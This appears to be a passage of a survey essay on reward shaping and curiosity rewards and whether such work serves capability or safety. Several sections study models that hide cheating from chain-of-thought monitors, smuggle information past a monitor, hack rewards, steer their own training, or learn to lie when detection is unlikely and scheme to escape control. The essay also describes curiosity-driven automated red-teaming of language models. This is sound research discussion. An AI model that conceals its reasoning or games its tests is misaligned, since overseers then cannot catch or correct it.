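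For example, suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 and a successful cheat earns 1. A grader that reads the model's reasoning subtracts 0.8 if the model admits to cheating there. An admitted cheat then earns 0.2, but a cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention still earns 1, so training favours silent cheating. If the grader can't see the reasoning, both kinds of cheating earn 1. The reward is still wrong, but it gives the model no reason to hide what it is doing. A monitor can then find the cheating, and the developers can repair the task or the grader. The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

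Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their loan experiment shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. They think the model was inclined not to mention nationality before training began.

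Evidence from OpenAI's models is also mixed. The company disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of its reinforcement learning, and argued that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning at its current scale. The rule is therefore mainly a precaution against what longer or stronger training might do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now measures how easy its models are to monitor both during training and before release.

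### When training stops early

The vase example compared the best policies under each reward, but training often stops before an agent finds the best one. Suppose a robot without shaping discovers the detour first, and training ends before it learns that the short path earns more reward, so the vase survives by luck. With the distance-based potential, each step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and each step away gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the robot is likely to find the short path sooner and break the vase. Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change the policy the robot has learned when training stops.

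Shaping can also protect the vase temporarily. If the potential is 3 points lower whenever the vase is broken, the robot loses 3 points immediately after breaking it. The robot needs more experience to learn that it will get those points back at the goal, and until then it may prefer the detour. Further training removes this protection, so a safer policy early in training is not evidence that the reward is safe.

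A safety penalty can also affect how fast an agent learns. On the SafeLife task with few green cells, PPO's reward leveled off after 2 million steps. The AUP agent matched that reward after 2.5 million steps, but it spent the first 1.1 million preparing its penalty, so it trained on the task itself for only 1.4 million. Turner and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the penalty acted as a shaping reward. This surprised them because the auxiliary goal contained no knowledge of the task. They also suggest that avoiding side effects may necessarily reduce the task reward of an optimal policy, but not of a policy learned in limited time.

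The distinction between rewards that change the speed of learning and rewards that change the goal therefore holds exactly only if the agent learns an optimal policy. A designer who adds potential-based shaping still has to check the trained agent for new side effects. An agent trained with a penalty like AUP's needs the same check, and the penalty doesn't make training safe, because the agent can still do serious damage while it is learning.

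## Whether curiosity and shaping count as capability or safety research

Capability research aims to make AI systems better at tasks, and safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Most work on shaping and curiosity rewards is capability research, judging by its stated purposes and what researchers measure. The clearest exception is automated testing, where a novelty reward helps one program find faults in another. Some safety researchers are also interested in how agents explore, and in curiosity as an unusual kind of reward.

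### Why developers might build curiosity into advanced agents

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to give advanced agents a curiosity reward because he thinks the agents won't work without one. He explains why in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026). He uses "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a future system that learns by methods similar to the brain's, including reinforcement learning.

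Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it, including the cortex, produces useless output at first and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn in this way and supplies the rewards that guide the other part. He calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. An AGI would need drives too, and he sorts the possibilities into three categories:

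| Category | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in future AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| B: everything else in the human system | Love, guilt, a sense of justice, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how these drives function and persuade developers to include them |
| C: anything else a programmer might choose | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes |

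Developers who want a working system have to include category A, which includes curiosity, but they can leave out social instincts. Byrnes notes that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, although they seem to lack some of these instincts. He therefore expects AGI to be curious by default but not to care about people.

Byrnes writes that curiosity drives "seem essential to good performance in ML" and cites Montezuma's Revenge. The evidence from Atari games supports a weaker claim. Go-Explore, which has no novelty bonus, scored five times as much as RND in Montezuma's Revenge, although it preferred to return to places it had visited less often. In the other hard games that Taïga and colleagues tested, bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. Language models also get better at mathematics with the task reward alone, but they start with knowledge from human text, and Byrnes's argument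 is about agents that start with none.

He thinks an agent needs curiosity mainly at the beginning. An AGI that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because it had learned that doing so helps, so developers could probably turn the curiosity reward off. The experimental evidence is mixed. CDE's bonus helped language models only when its weight fell during training, but agents in Montezuma's Revenge lost their skills as their bonus shrank.

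### Whether curiosity makes an agent less safe

Byrnes distinguishes capability (whether an agent succeeds) from alignment (whether it is trying to do the right thing). He argues that curiosity improves capability but harms alignment, because an agent may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. In an online discussion, he imagined an AI that finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare but hesitates to rescue him because it is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire.

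A reader replied that a rescuer needs curiosity to consider every option, and that an AI without it might not notice a fire hose. Byrnes answered that an AI that wanted to save him would look for options for that reason alone. He compared the objection to claiming that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero has no such drive and plays well because it can learn from experience when losing the queen is a mistake.

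Simple agents already have the incentive that worries Byrnes. An agent with a curiosity reward can earn more reward by tossing a coin forever than by reaching its goal, and RND agents took needless risks for novelty. These examples support his reasoning about incentives, but they don't show how strongly a much more capable agent would pursue its curiosity, or whether its developers would have turned the reward off by then.

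In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for more research on what agents should be rewarded for. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. A tiny change to the reward can completely change what an agent learns. For example, if AlphaZero earned +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become extremely good at losing. Byrnes wants researchers to look for a reward that would make an AGI care about people's welfare, partly by studying how the brain's rewards produce compassion.

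He begins by saying that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, while he estimates that teaching an AI takes dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One reader objected that the person has also had more than a dozen years of exposure to cars, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. Another agreed that these advantages explain much of the gap and doubted that better reward functions were the main cause. The objection weakens the example more than the proposal, which is mainly about what an agent will want, not how fast it learns.

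When a reader asked how existing research would fit into the new field of reward design, Byrnes answered that both curiosity and reward shaping would belong to it. He includes curiosity even though he thinks it makes the safety problem worse.

### Safety research that also advances capabilities

A method meant to improve safety can also make a system more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. They recommend that safety researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety goal and general capabilities, with capabilities measured by indicators such as reward in Atari games or image recognition accuracy. They argue that safety research should improve the balance between the two, and that more cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

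The penalty that Turner and colleagues tested in SafeLife greatly reduced side effects on one task and raised the task reward. On a harder task, it reduced side effects less and lowered the task reward. The first result is a larger safety gain but, unlike the second, it comes with a capabilities externality.

By this test, most work on novelty bonuses is capability research. For example, RND more than tripled the average score in Montezuma's Revenge. That is a gain on one of the capability indicators Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest, and there was no safety goal to weigh against it.

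This conclusion is an inference from their test. The fifth post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, assesses the capabilities externalities of individual research areas but doesn't name curiosity rewards or reward shaping. It says, for instance, that making models averse to gaining power would limit their capabilities by default. It favors research on honesty over research on truthfulness, because a more truthful model usually has to be more accurate as well. Its closest remark to the topic is that an agent's "exploration incentives" during training may differ from the goal that the trained agent pursues. It also warns that current methods for keeping an agent's options open might make the agent seek power, a concern that would seem to apply to empowerment rewards.

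Greater capability can also help safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent with a better model of the world may cause fewer unintended consequences, and that an agent that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible actions. A curiosity reward that improves an agent's world model could therefore reduce unintended consequences. But the same model could help the agent do harm more effectively, so they describe the overall effect of capabilities on safety as mixed.

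They also discuss the objection that researchers must advance capabilities before they can study some long-term safety problems. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that plenty of other people are already working on capabilities. A reader of the series raised the more practical difficulty that, in a competitive industry, a company holding back for safety gives its rivals an advantage.

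### What the experiments measure

Experiments on shaping and curiosity mostly measure how well or how quickly an agent learns its task. Ng and colleagues compared how fast agents learned to cross a grid. Pathak and colleagues recorded how often an agent reached a vest and how far it got in Super Mario Bros. Bellemare and colleagues counted points scored and rooms visited, and Berner and colleagues counted wins at Dota 2. Falls and lost lives count in these experiments as failures at the task. Jeon and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by penalising a simulated robot for straining its motors and hitting itself, but only the robot was at risk.

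Papers on language models have similar aims. Dai and colleagues put "efficient reinforcement learning" in the title of their paper on CDE. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues added a curiosity reward because a model's answers may become more alike during training. Their main reward compares different lines of reasoning, so it needs some variety.

Yang and colleagues list six intrinsic rewards for language models and match each with an older idea, such as ICM, RND or pseudo-counts. They warn that these rewards need careful tuning and can distort the learning signal, which is a concern about how well the model learns rather than whether it becomes harmful.

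*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures alignment quality, which sounds more like safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. The researchers added a curiosity bonus to make the answers more varied. They normally gave it only where the language model chose a token other than its most likely one, about 20% of the time. When they gave it for every token in a summarisation task, variety stayed about the same but alignment quality fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

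Alignment quality here is just the second model's score. Too much curiosity lowered the summaries' score, but this doesn't show that they were more harmful. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that learning people's preferences about tasks can be capability research, because users prefer smarter models.

These experiments don't measure harm, so a higher score or faster learning in them is no evidence that the agent is safer. The lack of harm measures also doesn't show that curiosity or shaping is dangerous.

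### Rewarding a tester for finding new faults

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. For a language model, human testers write prompts that might lead to unwanted answers, so that developers can correct the model before releasing it. Human testing is slow and expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to write the prompts. This model receives a reward when a classifier labels the first model's answer as unwanted.

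Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning makes an automated tester repetitive. Once it has found a few prompts that work, it gets no extra reward for finding different ones. Suppose a target has 20 different faults and a tester earns one point for each prompt that exposes a fault. A tester that exposes the same fault with 1,000 prompts earns 1,000 points, while one that exposes 15 faults but succeeds with only half of its 1,000 prompts earns 500. The second tester is much more useful to the developers, although it has the lower score.

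Hong and colleagues therefore added a bonus for randomness and two novelty bonuses, one for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and one for prompts that differed in meaning. When the target's task was to continue a piece of text, the curious tester was about as effective as testers without these bonuses, and its prompts were much more varied. When the targets followed instructions, it was both more effective and more varied. It also found faults in a model that had already been trained extensively to avoid toxic answers. An earlier method, which rewarded variety in the target's answers, did less to vary the prompts, because a tester can get varied answers from similar prompts.

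Several later methods build on this idea. *RedRFT* (2025) puts two of them in a common framework with three others: the curious tester, the earlier method that rewarded variety in the target's answers, and a tester with no intrinsic reward. Researchers can use it to compare the effects of different intrinsic rewards and of constraints such as avoiding gibberish. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made testers more effective but didn't automatically make their prompts more varied. On average, the untrained model's successful prompts were slightly more varied than those of the best trained testers. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but it also made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor testers.

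*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that testers can also earn a reward for variety by rewording the same few strategies, much as a language model can earn a novelty bonus in mathematics by rewriting one solution. *PIPETTE* instead rewards the tester for covering different strategies, and updates its record of known strategies during training so that the tester has to keep looking for others.

This research has a safety purpose, but the novelty bonus makes the tester better at its task, just as it does for a game-playing agent. The share of toxic answers measures the tester's success, and the target becomes safer only if developers correct the faults it finds. Someone else could use the same tester to find faults to exploit. In the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and his co-author judge that work on automated attacks against text models does little for general capabilities. In cybersecurity, however,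 they favour clearly defensive tools, such as detectors, over automated tools for breaking into systems.

### Exploring motives as well as actions

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that safety researchers should pay more attention to exploration. They distinguish two kinds that happen together during training. A model tries different actions, and it also varies in its motives and how it sees itself. By motives they mean features inside the model that influence its behaviour across many situations, not feelings. They use "shaping" in the ordinary sense of influencing, and the idea doesn't depend on a shaping reward or a curiosity bonus.

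Different motives can lead to the same rewarded action. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and four pass the tests. With GRPO, each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1. If three of the four came from trying to solve the problem and one from trying to exploit the tests, training strengthens all four equally. If developers could change the prompt so that all four came from trying to solve the problem, the model would earn the same reward, but training would strengthen a better motive.

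Riché and colleagues think this is safer than blocking actions that earn high reward, because blocking gives a model an incentive to find a way around the block, possibly by deceiving its developers. They expect capability researchers to improve how models explore actions anyway, since this makes training more efficient. Those researchers have less reason to care about a model's motives as long as it succeeds.

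One reader found this puzzling because a deceptive model takes the rewarded actions for bad reasons, so the fact that many motives fit the same actions seemed to be the problem, not the solution. The reply was that this description of deception is right, but the argument was about what pushes a model towards it, namely being cut off from high rewards. This answers only part of the objection, because developers who remove an incentive to deceive still have to find out which motive the model has.

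The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more generally, but this effect largely disappears if the training presents the behaviour as educational. In its research on reward hacking, Anthropic found a similar effect with inoculation prompts, which tell a model during training that an undesirable behaviour is acceptable in that setting. These prompts changed how the behaviour carried over to other situations, even when behaviour in training stayed the same. A model trained only on correct outcomes can still become more prone to reward hacking if its reasoning includes thoughts about exploits.

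Riché and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than decisive, because none of these results cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from the effect of exploring actions. Another reader proposed labelling competitive training as skills practice, so that the model would keep it separate from its values. This would work only if the skills carried over to normal use and any values learned in that training did not, which would take further experiments to establish.

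A model could also influence its own training through exploration hacking, deliberately controlling what it tries during reinforcement learning to change what it learns. Riché and colleagues see this as another reason for developers to influence how the model explores motives.

### A reward that depends on the agent's internal state

Byrnes qualifies his view of curiosity in *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his call for a new field. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in reinforcement learning are behaviorist, including most shaping rewards. Curiosity is a rare exception. If two agents walk into the same room in the same way, the one that can already predict what is there earns less.

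Byrnes thinks that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead capable agents to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. He argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from a lie and loses 3 if it is caught. It loses an average of 0.7 points per lie if observers catch 90% of its lies, but gains 1.4 if they catch 20%. The agent therefore learns to lie whenever the chance of getting caught is below two in three. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn more generally that it benefits from breaking rules unnoticed. He extends the argument to future language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than their training text.

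People often behave well when nobody is watching, and Byrnes thinks this is partly because they can get a reward just by thinking. Imagining a friend's approval feels good even if the friend never finds out. Byrnes thinks a safe AGI would also need rewards that depend on its internal state, not only on what it visibly does.

Curiosity rewards show that researchers can build a reward from an agent's internal state, but they are only a limited model for a safe one. Prediction error measures how well an agent can forecast what it will see, not whether it intends to deceive anyone. A visit count is an even weaker example because an observer could keep the same count by watching the agent.

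Rewarding an agent for its thoughts also risks teaching it to hide bad intentions, because it loses reward when a monitor detects them. For this reason, OpenAI recommends not showing a model's reasoning to its graders. Rewarding prediction error mostly avoids this risk. A curiosity reward can work with a crude measure of what the agent knows, since a mistake in a game usually wastes only training time. A reward for honest intentions would need a measure that stayed accurate even as a capable agent learned what the measure could detect.
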